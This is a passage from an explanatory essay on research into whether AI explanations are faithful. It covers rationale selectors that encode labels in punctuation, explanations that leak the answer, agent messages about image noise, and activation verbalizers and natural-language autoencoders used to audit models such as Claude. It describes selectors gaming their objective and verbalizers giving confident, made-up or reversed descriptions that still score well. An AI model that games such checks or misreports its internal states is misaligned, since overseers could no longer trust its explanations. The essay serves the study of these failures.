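| Deciding phrase | anyone | 100% | 100% |
| Full stop or comma | trained predictor | 100% | 50% |
| Full stop or comma | someone who doesn't know the code | 50% | 50% |

The phrase carries 2 bits, enough to identify the kind of review. The punctuation mark gives the predictor 1 bit and an outsider none, because every review contains both marks. From a glossary, an outsider could have learned that "punk" meant a child, which was a fact about the photograph. Here, an outsider would learn only that a full stop means "positive", and nothing about the reasons. The full stop really is in the review, so the selection misleads people only because they assume that the selected words are the reasons.

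Yu and colleagues call this failure degeneration. They set three conditions for a good selection. It should predict the label as well as the full text does, and it should consist of a few words in a few continuous pieces. The punctuation code meets both of these conditions, so they add a third:

$$H(Y \mid R^c) \ge H(Y \mid R) + h$$

Here $R$ is the selected text, $R^c$ is the rest of the text, $Y$ is the label, and $H$ measures the remaining uncertainty about the label. The condition requires this uncertainty to be at least $h$ higher given the rest of the text than given the selection. If the selector takes only a full stop, the deciding phrase is still in the rest of the text. Both uncertainties are then zero, and the condition fails for any positive $h$. If the selector takes the phrase, the rest of the text leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, and the condition holds for any $h$ up to 1.

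### Penalising what the selector leaves behind

To enforce the third condition, Yu and colleagues train another network, the complement predictor, to guess the label from the unselected words. If $L_p$ is the predictor's loss and $L_c$ is the complement predictor's, the selector pays a penalty of

$$\max\{L_p - L_c + h,\; 0\}$$

The penalty disappears only when the complement predictor does worse than the predictor by at least $h$.

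They tested it on reviews of a beer's appearance, with the original selector and with a label-aware one, which predicts the label from the full review and uses that prediction to choose words. Knowing the label should make a code easier to form. The table shows results when the selector could pick about 10% of the words. The last column gives the share of the selected words that matched human annotations.

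| Selector | Predictor's accuracy | Match with annotations |
|---|---|---|
| Random words | 65.7% | 17.8% |
| Original | 82.1% | 86.1% |
| Original with penalty | 83.5% | 86.5% |
| Label-aware | 87.1% | 68.4% |
| Label-aware with penalty | 86.2% | 85.7% |

Without the penalty, the label-aware selector gave the highest accuracy, within half a point of a classifier that read the full text, but its selections matched the annotations worse than those of every other method except random selection. Adding the penalty raised the match by 17 points and lowered accuracy by less than one point. The match score probably understates the problem, because the annotators marked whole sentences about appearance, so selecting a comma inside one of those sentences counts as a match.

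A second test used only the sentences about appearance and checked how much evidence the selector had left behind. A predictor given the full text was right 87.1% of the time. When the words chosen by the label-aware selector were removed, a separate predictor was still right 85.8% of the time. With the penalty this fell to 73.6%, still far above the roughly 50% expected from guessing. Two people who read the leftover text guessed the sentiment correctly 63.5% of the time with the original selector and 58.0% with the label-aware selector and the penalty. Even with the penalty, the selections missed a good deal of the evidence.

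A code can also use words that look more sensible than punctuation. In another version of the data, the original selector mostly chose colour words, such as "dark-brown/black color" from a positive review. With the penalty, the new method chose "huge tan" and "thick lacing" from the same review. Yu and colleagues suspect that the original selector and predictor had used some colours to mean "positive" and others to mean "negative", which was possible because most of the reviews begin with a colour. That predictor was right 76.4% of the time on new reviews, compared with 82.3% for a classifier that read the full text. The evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because colour can be a real reason to like or dislike a beer's appearance, which also makes such a code much harder to notice than a comma.

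### Have the remedies held up?

The remedies for this problem have only partly held up. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) lists several besides the complement predictor. Some give the predictor partial access to the full text, and others make the selector and the predictor share the layers that read it. Liu and colleagues argue that such methods can still fail because the selector itself creates the correlation between irrelevant words and the label. For example, full stops are equally common in positive and negative reviews, but if the selector happens to pick them slightly more often from positive ones, the predictor learns to associate them with positive reviews. This rewards the selector for picking them from positive reviews even more often.

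One experiment shows how readily a predictor can learn from meaningless fragments. A selector picked a random 10% of each review, and a predictor trained on these fragments reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews. A different predictor, trained on full reviews, got only about 58% from the same fragments, so they contained little real sentiment. The first predictor was less accurate on new reviews, which suggests that it had partly memorised the training set. But the selector learns from the predictor's performance in training, so the high training accuracy can still mislead it.

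To fix this, the researchers train an attacker, a second selector that picks words to make the predictor give the wrong label. If the predictor treats a full stop as a sign of a positive review, the attacker can pick one from a negative review. If the predictor relies on real praise, the attacker usually finds little to pick in a negative review. The researchers then train the predictor to assign equal probability to both labels for whatever the attacker picks. The attacker usually succeeded before this training, but only about half the time afterwards.

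The attack also made the selections match human highlights better. On hotel reviews about service, the F1 score, which rewards picking highlighted words and avoiding others, rose from 33.5 to 47.1 out of 100. Accuracy fell from 97.5% to 97.0%, so anyone who looked only at accuracy would have preferred the worse explanations. When Liu and colleagues added the attack to one of the strongest earlier remedies, the gains ranged from 0.2 points on reviews of hotel locations to 6.9 on reviews of beer's appearance. They ran the text experiments with a single random seed, so the smallest gains may be noise.

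Larger networks did not solve the problem. The standard design scored 20.0 on beer's appearance with BERT, a pretrained language model, and 48.8 with a small network, although the BERT figure comes from another team's experiments. Adding the attack to the earlier remedy brought the BERT score to 33.6.

Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, retested the complement penalty on film reviews and biology abstracts. They measured how far the predictor's confidence in the right label fell when they removed the selected words. The penalty increased the average fall from 0.21 to 0.35 for films and from 0.37 to 0.47 for abstracts, so the selected words contained more of the evidence. But it also worsened classification on the abstracts and the match with human highlights on the films.

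Their own method avoids the cooperative game. A single network learns to classify the full text and to mark the words that matter for each class. During training, the marked words are fed back into the network to test the marks, but the network is never trained to classify from them, so it can't learn a punctuation code. The fall in confidence was 0.85 for films and 0.70 for abstracts, and the network classified as well as an ordinary classifier. The marks could still exploit quirks the classifier already has, but Brinner and Zarrieß think training on many texts reduces this risk.

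### When a written explanation states the answer

A model can also explain its output in full sentences. Researchers often score such explanations by how well they help a person or another model predict the output, so the easiest way to get a high score is to state the output in the explanation.

If a machine message means "the answer is garage", then "the answer is garage" is a perfect translation but a useless explanation, because it gives no reasons. Adding reasons to the translation would be an invention. Researchers can also check a translation against the original message, but nobody has a record of the model's true reasons, so for explanations they rely on substitutes such as human highlights and observers' predictions.

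Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, tried to separate useful content from giving away the output. For each example $i$, the observer tries to predict the model's output $\hat y_i$ from the input $x_i$ alone, from the explanation $\hat e_i$ alone, and from both. An explanation leaks if it is enough on its own, in which case $k_i = 1$, and otherwise $k_i = 0$. The score, called LAS, is

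$$\text{LAS}_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i:\,k_i=k}\big(\mathbb{1}[\hat y_i \mid x_i, \hat e_i] - \mathbb{1}[\hat y_i \mid x_i]\big)$$

$$\text{LAS} = \tfrac12\,(\text{LAS}_0 + \text{LAS}_1)$$

Each $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the observer predicts correctly from the information after the bar and 0 otherwise, and $n_k$ is the number of examples in the group. The formula measures how much the explanations improve the observer's accuracy in each group and weights the two groups equally.

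Suppose an observer can predict 70% of a model's outputs from the questions alone. One method leaks the output in 900 of 1,000 explanations, and the observer predicts all 900 of those outputs correctly. The other 100 explanations mislead the observer, whose accuracy on them falls to 40%. Overall accuracy is 94%, but LAS averages the changes from the 70% baseline in the two groups, +30 and −30 points, so it is zero. A second method leaks the output in 500 explanations, and the observer's accuracy is 90% on those and 80% on the other 500. Overall accuracy is lower, at 85%, but LAS is 15 points.

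Hase and colleagues compared human explanations with a model's explanations of its own answers, generated in four ways. They used two datasets that include human explanations. CommonsenseQA has multiple-choice questions about everyday life, and the task in SNLI is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The observer was a language model with 220 million parameters.

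| Source of explanations | CommonsenseQA accuracy | CommonsenseQA LAS | SNLI accuracy | SNLI LAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 90.1% | 14.7 | 98.4% | 4.3 |
| Model answers, then explains | 92.3% | −1.3 | 100.0% | 4.3 |
| Model explains every option, then chooses | 88.5% | 10.3 | 99.8% | 6.7 |
| Model explains, then answers from that | 82.2% | 3.8 | 93.9% | 0.6 |
| Model explains and answers separately | 81.1% | −7.1 | 93.7% | −15.8 |

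On CommonsenseQA, the model that answered first and then explained had the highest observer accuracy but came fourth on LAS. Human explanations were second on accuracy and first on LAS. The exact LAS order is uncertain, because in a rerun with another random seed the answer-first model scored 6.3, above the model that explained before answering. But in all three runs it stayed below both the human explanations and the model that explained every option. On SNLI, the top three scores are too close to rank.

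The adjustment stops a method from gaining merely by leaking more often, but a leaking explanation still earns a point whenever the observer would otherwise have guessed wrong. Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, tested this on another set of explanations for CommonsenseQA. Sentences that only stated the answer had a LAS of 0.51, compared with 0.37 for human explanations. On a set of true-or-false questions, every such sentence leaked, so calculating LAS required dividing by zero.

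Jiang and colleagues' alternative first uses a small model to find words that reveal the answer by themselves. It then makes copies of each explanation with those words changed to fit other answers, and trains the observer to ignore whatever changes between copies. On CommonsenseQA, human explanations scored 1.30 and bare answers 0.03. Adding the bare answer to a human explanation hardly changed its score. The method measures only how informative an explanation is, and Jiang and colleagues note that it doesn't check whether the explanation is true.

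Penalising leaks during training has had limited success. Hase and colleagues rewarded a model when its explanations helped the observer, minus a penalty when the explanation was enough alone. In one version the reward was

$$0.8\,p(\hat y \mid x, \hat e) - 0.2\,p(\hat y \mid \hat e)$$

A bare statement of the output earns 0.6. With three options, an explanation that reveals nothing by itself but makes the output certain when combined with the question earns 0.73. The honest explanation has only a small advantage and is much harder to write. Training with this version was unstable. A related version that used gradients directly produced a statistically significant improvement in one of four comparisons, where LAS rose only from −15.8 to −10.1.

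Human ratings don't solve the problem either. Crowd workers' ratings of the explanations had little relation to LAS and were most closely related to whether the explanation alone gave away the output.

### Observers that already know the task

Large language models, now common as observers, create another difficulty. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked them to predict the labels that a smaller classifier would give to texts. The researchers chose texts so that the classifier was wrong on half of them, so always giving the correct label would match the classifier only 50% of the time. On several datasets, an observer that knew only the task and the class names matched it more than 70% of the time, apparently because it made many of the same mistakes even without an explanation.

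Adding explanations helped only a little with three of the four observers. When the task was to tell dentists, physicians and surgeons apart, one method described the dentist class with "teeth" and "Dentistry", while another listed academic words such as "Professor" as evidence against it. Both methods had the same average score.

Hiding the class names prevents the observer from just solving the task, but explanations can then again give away the answer, this time by revealing what the labels mean. Poché and colleagues tested a baseline whose only explanation was the name of the predicted class, so the observer could learn that "Class_0" meant "surgeon". It beat every concept-based explanation method they tested. They recommend including this baseline whenever researchers hide the labels. Their observers had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so stronger ones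 might make better use of explanations.

Another approach is to test whether an explanation helps predict the model's answer to a related question. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) show people and language models a question and a model's answer, with or without the model's explanation, and ask them to make this prediction. Everyone sees the first answer, so an explanation that only repeats it adds nothing. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) also uses related questions, and reports that explanations helped predict the answers of every model it evaluated. The punctuation code would do badly on such a test, because a full stop shows that one review is positive but not whether the verdict would change if the beer had no head.

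## Translations that contain what the message did not

The language models that Poché and colleagues used as observers could often predict a classifier's labels without any explanation, because they had learned the same task. Similarly, a translator that has learned enough about the situation can write a correct sentence that the message doesn't support. If the translation is scored only on whether it is correct, the message gets credit for information that came from the translator. Researchers have found this problem in agents that describe pictures to each other and in language models that answer questions about another model's internal state.

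### Agents that can communicate about noise

Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, rebuilt a picture game from the year before. The speaker saw two photographs, always of different kinds of object, and sent one of 100 symbols. The listener saw the same photographs in random order and had to pick the one the speaker meant. Reading a symbol as a name, such as "beaver" or "bayonet", assigns it more information than it can carry. Naming one of the game's 463 kinds of object takes 8.9 bits, and a single symbol carries at most 6.6. Picking one of two photographs takes only 1 bit.

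To find out what the agents had learned, Bouchacourt and Baroni calculated how similar each agent's internal representations were for every pair of photographs. They then correlated these similarities between the two agents, and between each agent and the input, which came from a network trained to recognise objects. The correlation was almost perfect between the agents (0.98) but much lower with the input (0.33). In the 4 runs out of 100 where the agents failed to learn the game, the correlation between them was lower (0.39) and their correlations with the input were higher (0.58 and 0.42).

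Photographs of the same kind of object became less alike in the speaker's representation, so the agents hadn't simply stopped distinguishing one beaver from another. The similarity between two avocados fell from 0.82 to −0.27, while the similarity between a telephone and a cabin in a field rose from 0.02 to 0.94.

Bouchacourt and Baroni then replaced the photographs with random noise. The table gives the listener's accuracy, which would be 50% by guessing. In the "different photographs" game, the speaker and the listener saw different pictures of the same two kinds of object, which should have made them more likely to name the objects.

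| Game used in training | Same photographs | Different photographs | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same photographs | 100% | 72% | 95% |
| Different photographs | 98% | 83% | 87% |

Agents trained on different photographs did better on noise images than on the game they were trained to play. When Bouchacourt and Baroni swapped which of two noise images was the target, the speaker's most likely symbol changed for more than 99% of the pairs. The symbols therefore seem to express a comparison between the two images, based on low-level properties that Bouchacourt and Baroni call "inscrutable". Translating such a symbol as "the beaver" would be correct whenever the target is a beaver, but the translator would have added the reference to a beaver.

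Some games have a different result. In *Mutual Influence Between Language and Perception in Multi-Agent Communication Games* (Ohmer, Marino and colleagues, 2021), the objects differed in colour, size and shape, and agents came to represent an attribute more accurately when their messages distinguished it. The agents also kept training to classify the objects during the game, and this training also favoured preserving those attributes.

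### Captions for messages about something else

Levy and colleagues translated protocols from a similar game. The speaker saw one photograph and sent six symbols from an inventory of 64, and the listener picked the photograph from a line-up. In the hardest version, every photograph in the line-up contained the same kind of object, such as a giraffe. The agents were right 93.6% of the time with one distractor and 70.5% with nine, so the listener could often use the message to distinguish one giraffe photograph from another.

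The translator began as a language model trained on English. Levy and colleagues trained it further on the agents' messages and on unpaired human captions. They then trained it to translate between the two so that translating a text and then translating it back would return the original.

The researchers used CLIP, a network that scores how well a text matches an image, to compare the translations with the photographs. The best average score was 0.19, compared with 0.29 for human captions and 0.15 for translations of messages from untrained agents, so it was less than a third of the way from the untrained agents' score to the human captions' score. It came from an easier game, in which the distractors belonged to other categories. Translations from the game that set giraffes against giraffes scored 0.18.

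One translation ended with "and a mouse", although the photograph showed no mouse. Levy and colleagues suspect that the translator had learned how long captions usually are and added words to reach that length. Comparing a translation with the photograph would not reveal an invented detail that happened to be true.

The agents in the hardest game used only 56% of the available symbols, compared with 66% to 73% in the other games, even though they had to make finer distinctions. Levy and colleagues conjecture, but didn't test, that these agents relied on low-level features such as camera angle, background and object size. The noise experiment makes this more plausible, but the comparison is loose because the speaker in this game never saw the distractors.

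If the conjecture is right, captions are the wrong standard. People wrote them to describe the photographs and never saw the messages, so scoring a translation against them measures agreement with the picture. Suppose half the photographs show giraffes and half show elephants, and the background is bright in 80% of the giraffe pictures but only 20% of the elephant pictures. The agents' message means only "bright background". A translator that renders it as "a giraffe" agrees with the captions 80% of the time, although the message supports only an 80% probability of a giraffe. If a reader of "a giraffe" is 99% sure of the animal, the divergence is 0.62 bits. The vaguer "an animal" has a divergence of 0.28 bits, so it's better on beliefs but would match the captions less well. (Neither translation mentions the background, which is what the message was about.)

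Other results from the experiment suggest caution about caption scores. The method scored 5.65 on BLEU when translating Chinese captions into English, and between 6.08 and 9.21 when translating the agents' messages. Levy and colleagues mention the smaller number of Chinese captions as one possible reason. Whatever the cause, the score can't directly measure how much information a message contains about its picture, since the Chinese captions scored lower even though people had written them to describe the pictures.

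The untrained agents are a weak control too. Translations of their messages scored only 0.07 BLEU, which suggests they hardly resembled captions. A stricter comparison would shuffle the translations of the trained agents' messages among the photographs. This would keep the typical wording of captions and remove only the link between each message and its picture.

There is some evidence that the translations did depend on the messages. Levy and colleagues trained several pairs of agents on the same game, and the photographs that produced good translations for one pair were not the ones that produced good translations for another. If the translator had only written captions typical of the dataset, the same photographs should have scored well for every pair.

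For future work, they propose translating the English back into the protocol and having the listener judge how much of the original survived. This test would detect lost detail, but a translator that always turned "bright" into "giraffe", and "giraffe" back into "bright", would pass it even though its English was wrong.

### Reading a model's activations

Translators of a large language model's internal state can draw on much more knowledge of their own. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token. Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, has 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers. The next layer computes from these activations, so they can hold information about the text and facts that the model has retrieved from its training.

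A verbalizer is a language model that describes another model's activations in words or answers questions about them. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained one that takes a prompt with a placeholder for each activation, followed by a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" After the verbalizer's second layer, they add the target model's activation $\mathbf{v}$ to the placeholder's own activation $\mathbf{h}$:

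$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \|\mathbf{h}\|\,\frac{\mathbf{v}}{\|\mathbf{v}\|}$$

The scaling makes the added activation as large as the one already there. The verbalizer then answers as usual, without receiving the text the target model read.

The message here is the activation, and the person asking the question usually already has the original text, so a verbalizer is most useful when it reports something the text doesn't show. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) call information privileged if someone can get it by inspecting the model's internal state but not by prompting the model.

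### Questions that the text already answers

Li and colleagues first examined six standard tests, with questions about facts related to something mentioned in the text, such as the currency of a country. They used Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 8B, with each model reading its own activations. They trained their main verbalizer with LIT (Latent Interpretation Tuning), which uses questions and answers about activations. For comparison, they gave an ordinary copy of the same model the original text and the question, with no activations. They counted a response as right if the correct answer appeared in its first 20 tokens.

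| Test | Llama, activations | Llama, text only | Ministral, activations | Ministral, text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country | 79% | 82% | 77% | 85% |
| Country a food comes from | 45% | 58% | 48% | 45% |
| Position an athlete plays | 66% | 59% | 59% | 57% |
| Sport an athlete plays | 84% | 76% | 78% | 83% |
| Company behind a product | 67% | 67% | 67% | 68% |
| Constellation of a star | 41% | 43% | 39% | 67% |
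| Average | 64% | 64% | 61% | 68% |

The activations helped on a few tests, such as the two about athletes for Llama, but not on average. Patchscopes, an older method that inserts a single activation into a model and requires no training, did worse than both, averaging 38% for Llama and 27% for Ministral.

These scores can't show whether the verbalizer used or ignored what the target model had computed. To see whether the verbalizer could have worked from the text alone, Li and colleagues trained a separate model to reconstruct the text from the activations. Given the activations of every token at one layer, it recovered the text almost word for word. An ordinary copy of Llama then answered the questions from these reconstructions and averaged 64%, the same as the verbalizer.

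The reconstruction from only the last token's activation kept the general form of the sentence but filled in wrong details. "After moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" became "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005". The result is still fluent and still about a team's new stadium, so the wording doesn't show which parts came from the activation.

### Facts that only one model has learned

To separate the target model's knowledge from the verbalizer's, Li and colleagues invented 72 people and gave each a country and five favourites, such as a food and a sport. They trained the target model on 500 short biographies and interviews about each person. Then they gave it only "My name is" followed by a name, and asked the verbalizer about the activations.

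The dataset has three versions. In the plain version, the facts fit stereotypes about the name, so Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes cricket. The shuffled version swaps facts between people, so he comes from France and likes skiing. The fantasy version uses invented names and facts, such as Gravos Brixuna, who comes from Veloria and plays Zephyrball. The table shows how often the trained verbalizer gave the fact the target model had learned.

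| Version | Country, Llama | Country, Ministral | Food, Llama | Food, Ministral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 72% | 100% | 19% | 28% |
| Shuffled | 3% | 1% | 3% | 3% |
| Fantasy | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The verbalizer evidently recovered the name from the activations and inferred the country from the name. When Llama had learned the shuffled facts, the verbalizer's answers matched the stereotyped country 94% of the time and the learned country 3% of the time. Someone who saw only the first row would probably miss this and conclude that the verbalizer reads countries out of activations quite well.

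The zeros in the fantasy row are harder to interpret. The target model had learned the facts, since it could complete a sentence about a person's country 86% of the time, but it may not have retrieved them while reading "My name is Gravos Brixuna". If it didn't, the verbalizer could not have found them in the activations. In a related test with at most ten possible answers per question, a simple classifier trained directly on the activations was right only 18% to 38% of the time. Even if the facts were missing, the verbalizer was wrong to answer "Pakistan" with no sign of doubt in the shuffled version.

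Li and colleagues also reversed the test by teaching fantasy facts to the verbalizer but not the target model. The verbalizer still gave the fantasy answers 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the question. Guessing among ten answers would succeed about 10% of the time, so luck could explain the lowest score but not the highest.

Karvonen and colleagues ran their own version of the shuffled test with verbalizers trained on about a million more varied examples. Accuracy on open-ended questions rose from about 5% without this training to about 14% for three openly available models, and reached 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. Only the name appeared in the text, so some of the target model's knowledge reached the verbalizers. I read the two papers as compatible. Verbalizers can pick up privileged information, but a correct answer to an ordinary question is poor evidence that they did. Both research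 groups worked mostly with small models.

### Recovering the text before asking questions

A verbalizer that answers questions directly interprets the activation and writes the answer in a single step, so when the answer is wrong, nobody can tell whether the verbalizer misread the activation or made up the answer. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) separate the two tasks. One model, the inverter, reconstructs the source text from the last token's activation without seeing any question. A different model, which the researchers don't train, then answers questions from the reconstruction alone. A person can read the reconstruction and check whether it supports the answer.

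Training the inverter only to reproduce the text wasn't enough to beat earlier verbalizers. The researchers therefore had it write eight reconstructions per activation, scored them, and trained it to prefer the better ones. The score is

$$R = 0.35\,G + 0.35\,D + 0.30\,A$$

$G$ measures how well the second model can answer a question about the gist, $D$ measures the same for a question about a detail, and $A$ measures the overlap in names and numbers with the source. The method, AVPO, beat the strongest earlier verbalizer by up to 17.1 percentage points on gist and 9.3 on details.

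The first two terms, $G$ and $D$, are outcome scores. In a smaller experiment, training on these two alone raised the gist score from 0.25 to 0.34 but lowered the overlap in names and numbers from 0.23 to 0.21. Adding $A$ brought the overlap back to nearly its original level. Repeated rounds of this training also made the text more repetitive. For one inverter, the share of reconstructions in which at least half the four-word sequences were repeats rose from 1.5% to 37%.

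Zhao and colleagues also tested the method on 250 one-sentence summaries of patient notes, which were unlike its training texts. The last row of the table shows how the answering model did without any text.

| Method | Correct name | Invented name | Age within two years | Correct sex | Main complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three earlier verbalizers | 1–9% | 87–99% | 32–39% | 99–100% | 46–52% |
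| AVPO before preference training | 0% | 6% | 49% | 96% | 38% |
| AVPO after preference training | 3% | 10% | 27% | 70% | 51% |
| No text | 0% | 0% | 20% | 70% | 11% |

The earlier verbalizers made up a name for almost every patient, while AVPO usually gave none. AVPO also rarely gave the correct name, so it improved by omitting names instead of making them up. After preference training, it identified the patient's sex no better than a model given no text. The earlier verbalizers recovered the patient's sex almost every time, so the activations did contain it.

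AVPO doesn't solve the problem Li and colleagues raised, because its inverter is meant to recover the source text, which an auditor usually has. If the target model had learned that Mohammad Aziz is French, a perfect reconstruction would still read "My name is Mohammad Aziz". The answering model might then guess Pakistan, but a reader could see that the reconstruction mentions no country.

### Withholding and swapping the message

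The same control works for picture games and verbalizers. Researchers can remove the message, or replace it with another, and check whether the translation changes. Removing the message gives a baseline for what the translator can produce without it. The text-only models provided such a baseline in the six standard tests.

The baseline needs as many attempts as the method it is compared with. Patchscopes produces one answer for each of the model's 32 layers and is scored as correct if any of them is correct. On the shuffled facts, it seemed to recover 24% of favourite sports and 27% of favourite board games. Li and colleagues gave an ordinary model the text and 32 attempts, and it got 19% on both.

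Verbalizers sometimes do better than a model that reads the text. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) report a test in which the verbalizer has to explain why a model is about to abandon a line of reasoning. Karvonen and colleagues' original verbalizer scored 2.10 out of 5 when given the activations of the last 50 tokens, more than the target model scored on the same question after reading the full text. With only the last activation, the verbalizer scored 1.26. Bauer and colleagues also create questions that the text doesn't answer by splitting a model's written reasoning in two, giving the verbalizer activations from only the first part, and asking about the second. They improved the verbalizer's training in several ways but say it still hallucinates frequently.

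When the text is enough to answer a question, withholding the activations can't show whether the verbalizer used them. Swapping in different activations can, if everything else stays the same. The invented people allow this kind of swap, because the sentence "My name is Mohammad Aziz" stays the same while the country the target model has learned for him changes from Pakistan to France. A faithful verbalizer would change its answer too. Li and colleagues suggest extending this test to any input on which the target model and the verbalizer would give different answers.

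A swap can also reveal words that a verbalizer uses too often. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test on fine-tuned models, each with its own word for the verbalizer to detect. For one family of models, "book" appeared in 40% of the descriptions of models whose word was something else. Suppose there are 20 equally likely words and the verbalizer always mentions "book" when that is the right one. A description that mentions "book" then raises the probability that the word is "book" from 5% to only 12%. If "book" appeared in 1% of the other descriptions instead, the probability would rise to 84%.

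Repeating the question takes less work than a swap but doesn't replace it. On a similar secret-word test, Bauer and colleagues sampled ten answers for each item and kept only the items where at least eight agreed. Accuracy rose from 47% to 94%, though only 19% of the items were left. This filter removes unstable guesses, but a verbalizer that infers Pakistan from a name will probably do so all ten times.

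The opposite test keeps the activation the same and rewords the question, which shouldn't change the answer. Li and colleagues asked about a sentence on New Zealand's fifty-cent coin. When they asked for the country's official currency, the verbalizer's answer was the fifty-cent coin, but when they asked for its monetary unit, the answer was the New Zealand dollar.

A translation that changes with the message can still be wrong about what the message means. In the giraffe example, replacing a bright picture of a giraffe with a dark picture of an elephant changes the message from "bright" to "dark" and the translation from "a giraffe" to "an elephant", so the translation appears correct. A photograph of a giraffe at night keeps the animal but makes the background dark. The message changes to "dark", and the translator calls the giraffe an elephant.

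## Descriptions of a language model's internal states, rewarded for reconstruction

Li and colleagues tested verbalizers trained on questions with known answers, but nobody knows the right answers for most of what a language model computes. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need known answers. A verbalizer writes an English description of an activation, and a second model, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The verbalizer's reward increases as the reconstruction gets closer to the original. Anthropic, the AI company where the team works, uses the method to inspect its Claude models before release.

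An autoencoder compresses its input into a short code and then rebuilds the input from that code. Here the code is English. The verbalizer is the speaker, the reconstructor is the listener, and the outcome score measures how close the reconstruction is to the input. The French–English–German game, in which the English drifted, had the same structure.

### The round trip

Both models start as copies of the target model, whose activations the researchers want to read. The researchers replace a placeholder in the verbalizer's fixed prompt with the activation, where a word would normally go. The verbalizer then writes four or five short passages, under 500 tokens in total. The reconstructor has only the layers up to the one that produced the activation. It reads the passages, and a learned linear adjustment turns its final activation into a guess at the original.

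Let $h$ be the original activation, scaled to length 1, $z$ the description, and $\mathrm{AR}(z)$ the reconstructor's guess. Training minimises the average squared distance between them:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\|h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\|^2$$

The reconstructor learns this by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by trial and error, as the French-to-English network did. In the versions for openly available models, it writes several descriptions of each activation, and training raises the probability of those that led to closer reconstructions.

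Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar h\|^2}$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average activation. A reconstructor that outputs $\bar h$ for every description has an FVE of 0, and a perfect one has an FVE of 1.

This objective doesn't require the text to be readable or to mean anything related to the activation, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out. For example, suppose activations record only whether a text is about dogs or cats and whether the model is treating the text as a test. All four combinations are equally common, and the animal accounts for 90% of the variance and the test for 10%. A reconstructor that has fully adapted to the verbalizer outputs, for each description, the average of the activations to which the verbalizer gives that description.

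| What the verbalizer writes | FVE | True claims about the test |
|---|---|---|
| True claims about the animal and the test | 1.0 | 100% |
| True claims about the animal, reversed claims about the test | 1.0 | 0% |
| True claims about the animal, random claims about the test | 0.9 | 50% |
| True claims about the animal only | 0.9 | none made |
| True claims about the test only | 0.1 | 100% |

Reversed claims score as well as true ones, just as swapping two signals in a Lewis game leaves every payoff unchanged. Random claims score no worse than silence because the reconstructor learns to ignore them, although in a real system they use up some of the 500 tokens. A verbalizer that never mentions the test loses only a tenth of the score, even if the test is the only thing an auditor wants to know about.

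### What keeps the text in English

In early experiments, the researchers started training from plain copies of the target model, and some runs produced garbled text while the FVE went up. The researchers therefore added a warm start, in which the verbalizer and reconstructor first learn from written summaries. To write these, Claude Opus 4.5 read text snippets cut off at random points and listed the features a language model would most likely be using to predict what came next. The verbalizer learned to produce the summary from the activation at the cut-off point, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the summary. The warm start alone gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

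Fraser-Taliente and colleagues got the summaries by asking a model what the language model "must be 'thinking about'", and they acknowledge that this wording is leading. So the verbalizer's way of talking about a model's processing comes from another model's guesses. The researchers tried to limit this bias by using mostly ordinary text instead of chats, but they did not study it carefully.

During the main training, the verbalizer also pays a penalty for departing from its initial style:

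$$\beta\, D_{KL}\big(\mathrm{AV} \,\|\, \mathrm{AV}_{\text{init}}\big)$$

This is the same divergence that the belief score uses, but it compares probabilities of wordings instead of probabilities of speaker states. $\mathrm{AV}$ is the current verbalizer, $\mathrm{AV}_{\text{init}}$ is the verbalizer just after the warm start, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the penalty preserves fluency. Unlike the fluency constraint in the translation game, it should also usually penalize a fluent sentence on an unrelated subject, because the initial verbalizer receives the activation, while the language model in the game never received the French. But the penalty can't correct mistakes that the initial verbalizer already makes.

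The length limit prevents another way to get a high score, which is to copy the whole text that the target model read. The texts are longer than 500 tokens, so a full copy doesn't fit, though the descriptions do sometimes quote sentences from them.

The warm start also affects what the words end up meaning. In the example, suppose the verbalizer's claims about the test are true with probability $p$ and reversed otherwise. An adapted reconstructor then recovers a share $(2p-1)^2$ of the variance due to the test, which is 36% if 80% of the claims are true and nothing if half of them are. Moving between mostly true and mostly reversed claims would mean passing through $p = 1/2$, where the reconstructor recovers none of this variance, so the reward pushes a mostly truthful verbalizer to be more truthful and a mostly untruthful one to be less so. This fits a result in *How robust are natural language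 autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum, where a small system with a warm start on deliberately false summaries reached almost the same FVE as a normal one.

### What improved with training and what did not

Training raised the FVE to between 0.6 and 0.8 for the three Claude models that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied (Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6). Each doubling of the number of training steps added about the same amount. For Gemma-3-27B, an openly available model, raising the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 processors.

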